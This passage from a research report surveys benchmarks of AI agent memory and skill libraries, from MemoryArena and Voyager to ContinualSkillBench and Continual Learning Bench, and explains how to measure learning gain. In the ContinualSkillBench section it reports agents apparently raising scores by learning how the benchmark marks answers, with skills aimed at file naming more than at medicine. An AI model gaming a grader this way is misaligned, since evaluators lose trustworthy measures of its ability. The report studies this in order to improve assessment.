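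Uddin and colleagues had three models vote on each criterion, and the result agreed with human annotators 88.3% of the time. If judges on other benchmarks disagree with people nearly as often, a two-point difference between systems at 93% and 95% means little. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) uses the same judge, GPT-4o mini, for every system it compares, which removes one source of unfairness.

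Mistakes in the answer key also distort scores near the top of the scale. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, an agent that was always right would score about 97%. The risk is greater when a model drafts the answers, so BEAM's human review matters. For Memora, people checked a random 5% of the conversations and rejected a whole batch if any of these did not match the intended facts.

Artificial dialogue can make recall too easy. Tavakoli and colleagues point out that many earlier histories join short sessions from different users, so the topic changes abruptly and the relevant part stands out. Each Memora conversation that changes a fact includes a phase where the user expresses the change, and automated checks reject conversations that introduce other personal details. Real users drop hints, contradict themselves and forget to mention things. Uddin and colleagues argue that a system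 that fails under these simplified conditions is unlikely to work under real ones. That seems reasonable for unaided recall, although real users can also repeat a fact or correct a mistake.

*Locomo-Plus* (2026) tests whether an agent can recall explicit facts and whether its replies stay consistent with constraints from earlier in a dialogue. The effect of dialogue length depended heavily on the type of question: as dialogues grew longer, recall of isolated facts held steady, recall of events declined gradually, and consistency with earlier constraints fell sharply. A LoCoMo score mostly reflects recall of facts and events.

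### From answering to acting

An agent at work has to notice when an earlier fact matters without being asked about it. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 701 tasks, which average 6.9 subtasks each. Every subtask is a separate session in which the agent searches, buys, plans or calculates. Later subtasks depend on what happened in earlier ones, which the agent can access only through its memory.

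In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six products that have to work together. In one run, it bought a compact soundbar and then needed a television mount. The instructions warned against pairing compact soundbars with low-profile mounts. GPT-5-mini bought a suitable mount when it had its full history in context. With keyword retrieval, the same model never received the soundbar's description and bought a low-profile mount.

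In the travel tasks, five to eight people join a trip one after another and make requests such as a breakfast that costs within 10% of another traveller's lunch. The search tasks add one condition at a time to a research question. The mathematics and physics tasks follow chains of results from academic papers, so the agent needs its earlier answers to derive later ones.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed in February 2026 and in a later run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Embedding retrieval fetches past text with a similar meaning, and Letta is a memory system that manages its own store.

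| Tasks | GPT-5-mini, full history | Sonnet 4.6, full history | Sonnet 4.6, embedding retrieval | Sonnet 4.6, Letta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 1 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Group travel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Web search | 6 | 6 | 27 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 21 | 37 | 37 | 16 |
| Physics | 50 | 40 | 63 | 40 |

(The original results label the first model GPT-5.1-mini. There are only 20 physics tasks, so one task is worth five points.)

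External memory helped most on web search tasks, whose records average more than 120,000 tokens. On shopping tasks, where an agent has to reuse exact product details, it did worse than using the full history.

These completion rates understate how well the agents did at individual steps. Sonnet 4.6 made 79% of the shopping purchases correctly. An agent with a 79% chance of getting each of six independent purchases right would complete only 24% of the tasks (0.79⁶). In the travel tasks, the same model with its full history satisfied 89% of the constraints but completed no trip, because a single wrong choice makes the whole plan fail.

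He and colleagues conclude that agents near the ceiling on LoCoMo do poorly when they have to act on memory. The evidence is indirect, because their main results include no LoCoMo scores for the same agents. Mem0, one of the systems they tested, was far from the ceiling in the LoCoMo figures above. The MemoryArena tasks are also harder in ways unrelated to memory. For the search tasks, the designers removed every question that an agent could answer in a single interaction.

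A better way to separate memory from other difficulties is to give the agent the information it should have remembered. He et al. put the correct results of earlier subtasks, with short summaries of useful procedures, directly into the context. Success rose by 1.6 percentage points on shopping (from 1%), 5 on travel (from 0%), 5 on search (from 6%) and 16 on mathematics (from 26%), which still left most tasks unsolved. Better recall would have helped, especially in mathematics, but these agents mostly failed for other reasons.

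In one search task, an agent failed even though it remembered its earlier work perfectly. The first subtask asked for a person whose first degree came from a different university than their later ones. The agent answered Barack Obama, who meets that condition, as do a vast number of other people. It kept that answer as the task added conditions, including a paper with an author who had won an award in geobiology, and gave Obama as its final answer with 95% confidence. An agent with no memory of the first guess might have done better.

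Scores also depend on the strength of the underlying model. In *Harness the Memory*, an August 2026 rerun of the travel tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, every memory design earned between 2.6% and 4.0% of the partial credit, whereas GPT-5-mini with keyword retrieval earned 45% in the original experiments. For an agent as weak as Qwen3-8B, the tasks show almost nothing about which memory design is better. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) does not treat published scores from a different model and protocol as matching baselines, and the same caution applies to comparing the Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini scores.

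### Knowledge of a workplace

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, May 2026) again uses questions and answers, but replaces personal conversations with records of agents working on websites, including online shops, a forum and ServiceNow, a platform for office administration. Its 451 questions cover what a colleague would learn from working on these sites: how pages look, how actions change them, how to carry out common procedures, which traps recur, and which assumptions from other sites are wrong there.

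The smaller version has 100 records totalling about 25 million tokens, and the larger has about 500 totalling 115 million. Both mix successful and failed attempts, and many questions can be answered only from the failed ones. LifelongAgentBench's replay method stores only successful attempts, so it would discard the evidence needed for those questions.

The memory system receives the records one by one. When a question arrives, it passes up to 200,000 tokens of evidence to a separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, which writes the answer. All memory systems use this same model, which makes them easier to compare. Without the records, Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.3% and the best frontier model in a separate check scored 14.1%, so general knowledge contributes little.

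The strongest ordinary retrieval baseline averaged 48.5% across the two versions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 69.3% by searching the records as plain files with GPT-5.4-mini. AgentRunbook-C, a version with written instructions and search tools, reached 72.5%. The coding agents used a stronger model to find evidence than the retrieval systems did, so the file-based method doesn't account for all of the improvement. They were also slow, taking roughly two to three minutes per question.

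A folder of old records and a search command were enough to answer most of these questions. Codex scored only about one point lower on the larger version of the test, which had about five times as many records. An assessor should therefore not infer that an agent has poor long-term memory from the lack of a memory product.

The questions about recurring traps, in which an inexperienced worker sends a screenshot and asks for help, come closest to testing whether an agent can decide what to do. On the smaller version, AgentRunbook-C answered 48% of them correctly, compared with 82% of the questions about page layouts and similar facts. Codex got only 52% of the trap questions right when Wu and colleagues gave it just the records that contained the answers, so finding the evidence was again not the only obstacle.

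### What a recall score says about acting

A high recall score shows that an agent can retrieve stored information when asked about it. Agents need this ability for tasks where they can't get the information any other way. But a high score doesn't show that the agent will recognise when a fact matters, drop an early guess, or carry out a long plan without a mistake. The MemoryArena experiment with supplied answers shows how large the remaining difficulty can be.

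A low score is even weaker evidence about what the agent can do. GPT-5.2 did badly at remembering Memora's quarterly histories because much of the history was missing from its context. Storing the history differently could change the result without changing the model. An agent can also manage without remembering information if it can look it up again, which took only one or two extra queries in Continual Learning Bench's database test.

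To argue that an agent is unable to do something, it is more useful to give it the facts it might have gathered over weeks of use and then test it on the proxy task. If it still fails, better recall of those facts would not be enough to make it succeed. He et al. caution that such a test is hard to make complete, because success can also depend on procedures learned through practice, and even people may not know the best way to write those down.

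## What have agents with skill libraries shown, in Minecraft and elsewhere?

Agents with skill libraries often do better than agents that start every task fresh. When researchers have checked why, they have found that the stored skills explain only part of the improvement, and sometimes none. Finding out whether the skills help requires testing whether the agent does worse without them, not just counting them.

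### How Voyager learned a skill

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described Voyager, a GPT-4 agent, as the first language-model agent that kept learning in Minecraft without human help. Minecraft suits a skill library because later tasks build on earlier ones. Players use the materials they gather to make tools that can mine better materials. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron, and an iron one can mine diamonds.

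Voyager chooses its own tasks by prompting GPT-4 to propose the next one, a method called an *automatic curriculum*. The prompt lists the agent's inventory, health, position and surroundings, along with the tasks it has completed and failed. It also includes the goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible and an instruction not to propose anything too hard for the agent's current resources and skills.

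Suppose the agent has a stone pickaxe and four blocks of cobblestone, and GPT-4 proposes crafting a furnace.

1. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function, `craftFurnace`, and the game runs it. A furnace needs eight blocks of cobblestone, so the attempt fails, and the game reports that four are missing.
2. GPT-4 receives this message with its earlier code and any error messages, and rewrites the function to mine the missing stone first. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager would drop the task and ask the curriculum for another.
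3. A separate call to GPT-4 compares the task with the agent's new inventory. It either accepts the result or suggests a correction. Wang and colleagues call this *self-verification*.
4. Once the checker accepts the result, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the function. The library stores the function under an embedding of that description.
5. Later, the curriculum proposes smelting five pieces of raw iron. GPT-3.5 drafts some general advice for the task, and Voyager uses the advice and the latest game feedback to retrieve the five skills with the most similar descriptions. One of them is `craftFurnace`. GPT-4 then writes `smeltFiveRawIron`, which calls `craftFurnace` if the agent has no furnace.

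The first four steps are an invented example of the usual process, but `smeltFiveRawIron` and its call to `craftFurnace` come from the skills that Wang and colleagues published.

The new skill is too specific, as its name suggests. GPT-4 was told to write generic, reusable functions, yet this one smelts exactly five pieces of iron and always burns coal. Other published skills mine ten blocks of deepslate or catch five fish. An agent that needs eight pieces of iron may have to write another function, so its library can grow without adding many new abilities.

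Retrieval seems to have worked well. In a check of 309 retrievals, the right skill was among the five results 96.5% of the time.

### What Voyager's library added

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, with 160 rounds of prompting each time. It collected 58, 63 and 67 different items, on average about 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the best of the three comparison agents. AutoGPT breaks a goal into smaller ones, and here it also used GPT-4. Voyager made its first wooden, stone and iron tools after an average of 6, 11 and 21 rounds, compared with 92, 94 and 135 for AutoGPT. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of its three runs, and AutoGPT never made one.

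These comparisons do not isolate the library's effect, because AutoGPT also lacked the automatic curriculum and self-verification. A more useful control is Voyager with only the library removed, which reached the wooden, stone and iron milestones after 7, 9 and 29 rounds. The full version reached the iron milestone after 21 rounds, but with three runs each and a spread of 7 to 11 rounds, the difference could be chance. The version without a library never made a diamond tool, but the full version did so in only one run. The number of items found is better evidence for the library, because it tended to level off late in the runs without one.

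Other parts of the system had larger effects. When Wang and colleagues replaced the curriculum with a random order of items to obtain, the number of items found dropped by 93%. Removing self-verification cut it by 73%. With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5. A hand-written curriculum also did worse than the automatic one, but it was a sequence of ten tasks leading to a diamond, so it wasn't designed to produce variety.

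In the most informative experiment, Wang and colleagues moved the agent to a new world, emptied its inventory, kept its skill library, and set four tasks it had not seen before. With an empty inventory, the agent could not benefit from items such as an iron pickaxe, which would help it regardless of what it knew. The table shows the average number of rounds needed and the number of successes in three attempts, each limited to 50 rounds.

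| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | – (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2/3) | 30 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |
| Voyager | 19 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |

The library reduced the number of rounds by between 22% and 47%. It hardly changed how often Voyager eventually succeeded, which was in 12 of 12 attempts with the library and 11 of 12 without it. A limit of 25 rounds would probably have made the difference in success much larger, because every average was above 25 rounds without the library and 21 or less with it.

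AutoGPT went from no successes to four when it was given Voyager's library. Skills stored as code can therefore help an agent that did not write them, and an assessor cannot assume that an agent learned all its skills itself.

### Limits of the Voyager results

One reason the version without a library did so well is that GPT-4 already had extensive knowledge of Minecraft. Wang and colleagues gave the curriculum access to a Minecraft wiki but considered this optional, because even GPT-3.5 had good knowledge of the game. GPT-4 still made mistakes, such as proposing a copper sword, which does not exist in the game, and trying to burn cobblestone as fuel. Feedback could correct these mistakes, and the agent did not have to discover the general route from wood to diamond.

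The agent also had a lot of help with movement. It controlled the game through Mineflayer, a programming interface with functions for finding a path or eating food, and Wang and colleagues added more functions. One call to `mineBlock` finds blocks of a given type within 32 blocks, walks to them, digs them out and collects them. A Voyager skill is mostly a sequence of such calls. The agent saw no images, and if it died it came back nearby with its inventory intact. These results don't show that a similar library would help an agent that works from the screen with a mouse and keyboard.

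Three runs are too few for a world that varies this much. One run passed through desert and jungle and collected cactus and bamboo. Another crossed snowy plains and collected a snowball. Oak planks and acacia planks count as different items, so an agent that wanders through several kinds of forest scores higher.

The agents also worked on different tasks in the exploration runs, because the curriculum adapts to the terrain and to past failures. An agent could find more items because it had better skills, landed in richer terrain or chose easier tasks, and the item total does not show which. The tool milestones and the four tasks in the new world are better measures because every agent had the same targets.

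### What later Minecraft tests changed

*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) reran Voyager with GPT-4o, changing the prompts only where necessary. The newer model was slower, needing 11 rounds to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, compared with 6 and 11 in the original. It made an iron pickaxe within 30 rounds in two of three runs. Smyth and Suglia suggest that the prompts may be responsible, since Wang and colleagues wrote them for the older model. A low score from such a system does not show whether the model, the skill library or the wording of the prompts caused it.

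Smyth and Suglia then gave the agent screenshots and five fixed building tasks, such as a wall and a pyramid, with ten attempts at each. The agent's checker reported 20 successes in 50 attempts. A manual review confirmed 18 of them, and the other two were failed pyramids. In a normal Voyager run, such false successes enter the library as working skills. Wang and colleagues had already seen the opposite error, which only keeps a good skill out of the library. In their example, the checker did not accept string from a spider as proof that the agent had killed one.

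In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the advantage of knowing Minecraft. They started with 3,382 short tasks and used Claude Opus 4.6 to discard those that depend on the game's peculiar rules, such as crafting recipes, which left 1,497. They then combined up to four of these into longer tasks without stating every prerequisite in the instructions. For example, an agent told to mine a block may have to work out that it must first prepare a tool. Each task has a prepared starting scene and fixed rules for checking progress, such as whether an item is in the inventory.

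In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 77.7% of the single-step tasks in *MineExplorer* and 23.9% of the longer ones, while GPT-5.4 completed 40.4% and 7.6%. The tasks may favour Opus 4.6 because it helped to select and write them, although people reviewed every task and removed about a fifth. *MineExplorer* scores each task separately, so it does not measure learning. But presenting its tasks in sequence would avoid two of Voyager's problems, because every agent would face the same tasks and recalling the game's recipes would help less.

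### Recombining skills in a simulated home

*EmbodiedCLBench* (October 2026) tests learning with the simulated housework described earlier. It has 168 basic tasks of two actions each and 100 advanced tasks of four, and each action takes three steps. At every step, the agent sees an image and picks from a list of moves rather than controlling a body directly. The simulator cannot carry out some of these moves in the current state. The agent is allowed up to three more steps than the shortest route needs.

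Before each advanced task, the agent completes two related basic tasks. It then gets either the full record of those attempts or a short skill summary that it wrote itself. The researchers tested Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, each in four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. The average success rate on the advanced tasks across the eight combinations was 8% with no experience, 35% with the full record and 30% with the summary.

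The full record did better than the summary in five of the eight combinations, and there were sometimes large differences in both directions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the summary scored 34% and the record 16% in the Hermes harness, while in Codex the summary scored 26% and the record 52%. Whether raw history or written skills work better seems to depend heavily on the surrounding software.

The researchers also varied the number of actions in an advanced task from three to six, using Qwen3.8-Flash in the Hermes harness. As the number of actions rose, success without experience fell from 28% to 4%, and success with the full record fell from 72% to 32%. The gain from experience therefore shrank from 44 points to 28. Most of that drop came between three and four actions, and the gain then stayed at around 30 points.

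Much of the gain may come from learning how the simulator works, which makes this weaker evidence that agents recombine skills. A single basic task raised success from 8–10% to 28–40%, and up to five more brought no consistent improvement. A basic task contains only two actions, while an advanced task contains four, drawn from at least two categories of housework, so one example could not have taught all the parts. The agents also chose impossible moves much less often after the learning phase. A simple check would be to give the agent unrelated basic tasks, which would teach the simulator's rules but not the relevant skills.

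### Libraries that agents fill but do not reuse

The call from `smeltFiveRawIron` to `craftFurnace` shows that reuse can happen, but it doesn't show that reuse is common. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) measured how often reuse happened in two systems for mathematics.

LEGO-Prover writes proofs in Isabelle, a language that a computer can check, and stores *lemmas*, small proved results that could help with other theorems. It accumulated more than 20,000. The published logs cover the final attempt at each problem it solved, and only 1,233 lemmas appeared in the prompts for those attempts. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. A search for lemma names, which allowed for small edits, found six cases of reuse.

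TroVE, the other system, writes Python functions to solve word problems. Over 3,201 test questions, it stored 15 functions and reused two of them in a total of three correct solutions.

Both systems had reported higher accuracy than simpler methods, so something other than reuse must have helped. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues changed LEGO-Prover so that it could not share anything between problems, and it solved one fewer problem than the original on a sample of 12. They also stopped TroVE from importing functions from its library but kept the number of attempts the same, and it did better in three of the four subjects tested. They conclude that the systems mainly benefited from correcting their own mistakes and from choosing the most common answer among many attempts.

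A library can also look useful because the system that builds it does more work. In the follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o solved 29.3% of a sample of problems, compared with 23.1% for a method with no library. Both had 50 attempts per problem, but each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much. When the researchers gave both methods the same budget, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8% and the method with no library solved 23.1%.

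These studies used models that are now old, and the tests may have offered little to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked through the questions TroVE had answered and suspected that they were too diverse for reuse, and that standard Python libraries already covered the parts they had in common. In Minecraft, by contrast, almost everything requires wood, stone or a furnace. The absence of reuse in mathematics shows that a system can fill a library and improve its score without using what it stored, but it doesn't show that agents cannot reuse skills.

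### ContinualSkillBench

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) compares a skill library with plain history on streams of tasks built so that reuse should be possible. It covers law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work, with 100 tasks in each, all taken from existing benchmarks.

The tasks are meant to build on one another, as in the finance stream. Task 1 is to find how much cash a company had in each of two years, and Task 7 is to find one figure from its tax receivables. Both require finding the right row, column and unit in a financial table. Task 35 adds a percentage calculation. Task 50 is to judge whether a company could pay its short-term debts, which requires calculating a ratio. Task 81 is to write a program that reads several data files and calculates the company's cost of capital.

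Guan and colleagues ordered the tasks with a dependency graph. In each domain they sampled 200 pairs of tasks and asked GPT-5.4, for each direction, whether doing one task would teach skills useful for the other. A clear "yes" became an arrow from the first task to the second. They sorted the tasks by difficulty and removed any arrow from a harder level to an easier one. Within a level, a program repeatedly picked a task with no remaining arrows pointing to it. If several qualified, it chose the one with the most outgoing arrows, so that tasks likely to help many others came early. If the arrows formed a loop, it broke the loop at the task with the most outgoing arrows.

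Human annotators agreed with 89% of a sample of 400 judgements. However, 100 tasks make 4,950 possible pairs, and GPT-5.4 received only about 4% of them. The graph therefore contains little information about most tasks, and difficulty probably affects the order more than the arrows do.

To check the result, the researchers had another model list the core skills each task requires. On average, 35.5% of a task's core skills had appeared earlier in the stream, and 69.5% of tasks shared at least one with an earlier task. Counting only the previous five tasks, 25.7% of core skills had appeared before, compared with 20.4% when the tasks were in random order. This last comparison used a different method of matching skills. The streams therefore offer some opportunity for reuse, but most of the core skills a task needs are new.

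For each task, the agent sees its current skills, does the work and receives a score with feedback. It can then write a new skill or revise an old one. This raised the score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and domain compared with stateless runs, which Guan and colleagues call "independent". The average gain was 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are *normalised*, which here means that they count only tasks where the agent produced a valid output in every setting compared.

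That comparison does not separate the library's effect from the effects of everything else the agent carried over, including its history and feedback. Guan and colleagues therefore added a third setting, for two models and three domains, in which the agent kept its history and feedback but could not create or change skills.

| Model and domain | Independent | History and feedback only | With a maintained library |
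|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.432 | 0.542 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.380 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.633 | 0.595 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, finance | 0.438 | 0.403 | 0.460 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
| Mean | 0.469 | 0.585 | 0.582 |

On average, history and feedback produced the whole gain, and maintaining a library added nothing. In law and finance, the library was ahead in three of four cases, with a mean of 0.560 against 0.549, but in healthcare it was behind with both models. These differences are too small to show which method is better.

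The type of task seems to matter more. On questions with one exact answer, agents with the library did better than agents with history alone in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. Agents with history alone did better on open-ended answers in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that written skills help with fixed procedures and strict output formats, but can make an agent rely too much on earlier solutions when a question is open-ended. Some categories are very small. In finance, GPT-5.3-Codex's improvement on exact answers, from 0.364 to 0.455, is one more correct answer out of eleven.

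Part of the gain probably comes from learning how the benchmark marks answers. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on exact-answer healthcare questions rose from 0.321 to 0.857, both with history alone and with a library. The model seems unlikely to have learned that much medicine from a few dozen questions. One skill that Opus 4.7 wrote for medical advice begins with a warning to write the output file before doing anything else, and gives the pattern for the file's name. These instructions help with the benchmark but would be almost useless to a doctor, though the same skill also contains notes on vaccine schedules.

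### Library size and skill use

Guan and colleagues examined the skill libraries of two models and found that the weaker one, GPT-4o, wrote more skills but called them less often. It ended with 384 skills over the five domains, compared with 205 for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-4o tended to store a new narrow skill where GPT-5.3-Codex combined several experiences into one. GPT-4.1-mini graded the skill files, and the average score was 5.68 for GPT-4o and 7.94 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Files that the agent could not load scored zero. GPT-4o's average gain was also smaller, at 0.077 compared with 0.098.

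How often an agent uses its skills is a better measure than how many it has, but it can also mislead. *SkillFlow* (2026) tests whether agents can discover, revise and reuse skills over a sequence of tasks. Its 166 tasks are grouped into 20 families, and the agent starts each family with an empty library. According to a survey, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), using its own skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate from 62.65% to 71.08%, a gain of 14 tasks. Kimi K2.5 had a skill-use rate of 66.87% but completed only one more task than it did without skills, and GPT-5.3-Codex completed ten fewer.

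The last result seems to conflict with ContinualSkillBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had the largest gain of the three models tested. The tasks and the rules for updating skills differ, so neither result describes how well the model learns in general.

The finance stream could not test Qwen3-32B's learning because the model was too weak. Guan and colleagues stopped the run after 32 tasks, when more than half of the model's shell commands had failed.

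### Skills written by people

Testing an agent with skills it wrote itself will underestimate how much good skills could help if the agent writes poor ones. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit of skills written by people. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight domains, and the results cover 18 combinations of model and harness. Each agent attempts every task with and without a folder of relevant skills. Each skill must teach a method for a class of problems, and reviewers reject any that give away the answer. The instructions never name a skill, so the agent has to find the ones it needs.

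Human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination of model and harness improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In cybersecurity, the domain closest to many safety cases, the average rose from 29.5% to 48.4%, though there were only seven tasks. The harness mattered here too. With skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

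The average gain probably overstates how much skills help in ordinary work. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, leaving tasks where skills tend to matter. They also gave the agents a small set of skills chosen for the task, whereas an agent in use may have to search a large and untidy collection. Focused sets of up to three modules worked better than exhaustive ones.

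Li and colleagues then had agents write their own skills before solving each task. All three combinations tested did worse than with no skills, by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while human-written skills raised the same three by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some agents never found the files they had written, some spent effort they needed for the task on writing skills, and some followed confident but wrong instructions. The result shows that a library can make an agent worse, but it doesn't test learning from experience, because the agents wrote the skills before they had tried the task.

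SkillsBench scores from different studies may not be comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used the 87 tasks of version 1.1 and found that only 79 were also in the 86-task version that an earlier study had used. Some of those 79 had new instructions, skills or environments.

### Testing a library by removing it

An assessor has to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without its skill library to find out what the library contributes, because the library's size is not evidence of capability. For an agent already in use, this means starting both runs from copies of its accumulated state, with the library removed from one copy.

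The copy of the agent without the skill library should keep its history. If the assessor deletes both, the difference in performance between the copies will include the effect of past conversations and feedback, which accounted for the whole average gain in ContinualSkillBench's three-way comparison. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend changing as little as possible for the same reason. Both copies also need the same amount of compute, since LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared once the comparison method could use as much.

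The assessor should record how long each task takes as well as whether the agent succeeds. In Voyager's new-world test, removing the library led to only one fewer success in twelve but made every task slower. It also helps to look at individual tasks, because a library that fixes ten failures and causes ten new ones changes what the agent can do without changing the average. *Dynamic Agent Skills* describes SkillGen, a method that takes both the fixes and the new failures into account when selecting skills.

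*SkillBuffBench* (2026), a design published in November, combines several of these comparisons. Agents attempt research tasks in biology and materials science with no skill, with a skill chosen for the task, or with an installed library from which they have to choose. Each condition runs with and without memory, in four harnesses. This should show whether skills still help an agent that remembers its earlier work, and how much of the benefit is lost when the agent has to choose the skill itself.

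If removing a skill library makes no difference, this agent gets little from these skills on these tasks, but it might still benefit from better ones. In SkillsBench, the same three agents that did worse with their own skills did much better with skills written by people. Users can install such skill files in a deployed agent without changing the model, so an inability argument that covers this use also needs a test with the best relevant skills that people can write.

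## How can learning be told apart from ability the model already had?

An assessor can separate learning from prior ability by measuring the gain, which is the difference in score between matched stateful and stateless runs. Even a steadily rising stateful score is not enough on its own, because the later tasks may be easier.

An agent's score can also fall while it is learning, if the later questions are harder. Bajaj (2026), in *Measure Learning at Steady State*, gave the model GPT-5.6 Luna 174 questions about a Formula 1 database in a fixed order. With its full history, the model answered 22 of the first 40 questions correctly and 13 of the last 40. When it started every question fresh, its score also fell, from 19 to 11, so the last questions were harder. The fresh agent's exploratory queries rose from 3.95 to 5.58 per question, while those of the agent with its history fell from 1.23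 to 0.95. Guan and colleagues also put the harder tasks later in ContinualSkillBench, so a raw score curve from that benchmark would be just as hard to interpret.

A high total score is no better evidence of learning. In an August 2026 talk, Asawa compared a strong model that never improves with a weaker one that improves steadily but still finishes behind. The strong model ranks first on total score, even though only the weaker one learned.

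### How Continual Learning Bench makes learning possible

Continual Learning Bench (June 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to build tasks on which this comparison means something. Asawa and colleagues accept a task stream only if it meets three criteria:

- **Headroom.** Agents start well below the maximum score, because the knowledge they need is specific to the stream and they could not have picked it up in training.
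- **Shared structure.** The tasks have something in common that an agent can discover and reuse, and nobody tells the agent what it is.
- **Informative feedback.** Earlier tasks produce observations, such as error messages or failed tests, that help with later ones.

The benchmark has 301 tasks in six domains:

| Domain | Tasks | What an agent can learn | Score for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels are in use, including those silent at the moment | Overlap between the reported and true channels |
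| Bug fixing | 19 bugs | The layout and tests of two Python projects | Steps saved out of 40, if the fix works |
| Survival forecasting | 20 datasets | Which traits affect survival in a fictional disease | Improvement on quoting the dataset's average |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Table names, price units and other conventions | Queries saved out of 15, if the answer is right |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | Profit per hand |
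| Sales forecasting | 12 years | How demand for furniture grows in three cities | 1 minus the relative error |

Two of the benchmark's authors review each stream, and then two or three experts in the field judge whether it resembles real work and rewards knowledge from earlier steps, and whether performance should visibly improve. The experts spent an average of 2.14 hours on each round of review.

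The experts' approval does not prove that anyone can learn the structure in practice. They judged the survival forecasts learnable, but no agent made much progress on them. The survival stream also gives agents no scores between tasks, so they can only check one study against another. In November 2026, the project was still working on human baselines for some tasks. Until those baselines exist, nobody can tell whether a flat result on survival forecasting reflects poor learning or a task that is too hard.

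The database migration after question 20 changes data as well as column names. Besides the new price column described earlier, the designers add a column for verified purchases to the office-products data but fill only 70% of its rows. They split the dates of musical-instrument reviews into year and month columns and delete 30% of the original dates. They also replace the table of instrument attributes but keep the old one under a new name, with some rows missing. The new price column is right but the new verification column is incomplete, so an agent can't just trust the newest data. According to Asawa, the agent knows that a migration has happened and has to work out which parts of its earlier knowledge still hold.

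### Gain and normalised gain

A hard question lowers both the stateful and the stateless score, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the gain.

On the database questions, a correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that answers question 8 after one query scores 0.93. If the same agent needs three queries when it starts fresh, its stateless score is 0.80 and the gain is 0.13. If its fresh attempt is wrong, the gain is 0.93. Asawa and colleagues report that the stateless score on this stream often dropped to zero. Much of the gain therefore came from avoiding failures rather than saving queries.

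The six domains use different units, which makes their gains impossible to average directly. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide each gain by the agent's headroom:

normalised gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean)

An assessor needs an agent's absolute warm-start score as well as its normalised gain. Suppose the maximum score is 1. Agent A scores 0.40 when it starts fresh and 0.55 with its accumulated state, so its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. Agent B goes from 0.80 to 0.85, so its normalised gain is 0.05/0.20, also 25%. If the assessor considers any score above 0.80 dangerous, memory takes B over the threshold, while A remains far below it.

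Dividing by headroom also exaggerates strong agents' losses. If memory lowered each agent's score by 0.05, A's normalised gain would be −8% and B's would be −25%.

Asawa acknowledges that a weak system can look impressive on gain, and recommends reporting gain, score and cost together. On survival forecasting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the twelve systems tested, 0.80 in total, but the lowest final score, −0.78. Its stateless total was −1.58, much worse than predicting each dataset's average, so it could improve a lot and still forecast poorly.

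Stateless scores can also put agents in the wrong order. In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) ran 30 of the database questions without a migration. Without memory, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.46 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.33. With the best memory system tested, Sonnet reached 0.75 and Opus 0.72. This last difference is small and rests on five runs per model, but anyone who had tested the models only without memory would have expected Opus to be well ahead.

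### Results on Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory, most of them five times on every stream. These are some of the results, with 95% intervals:

| Model and memory | Normalised gain (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $39 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18 |
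| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full history | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history | 16.4 ± 3.8 | $8 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $63 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14 |

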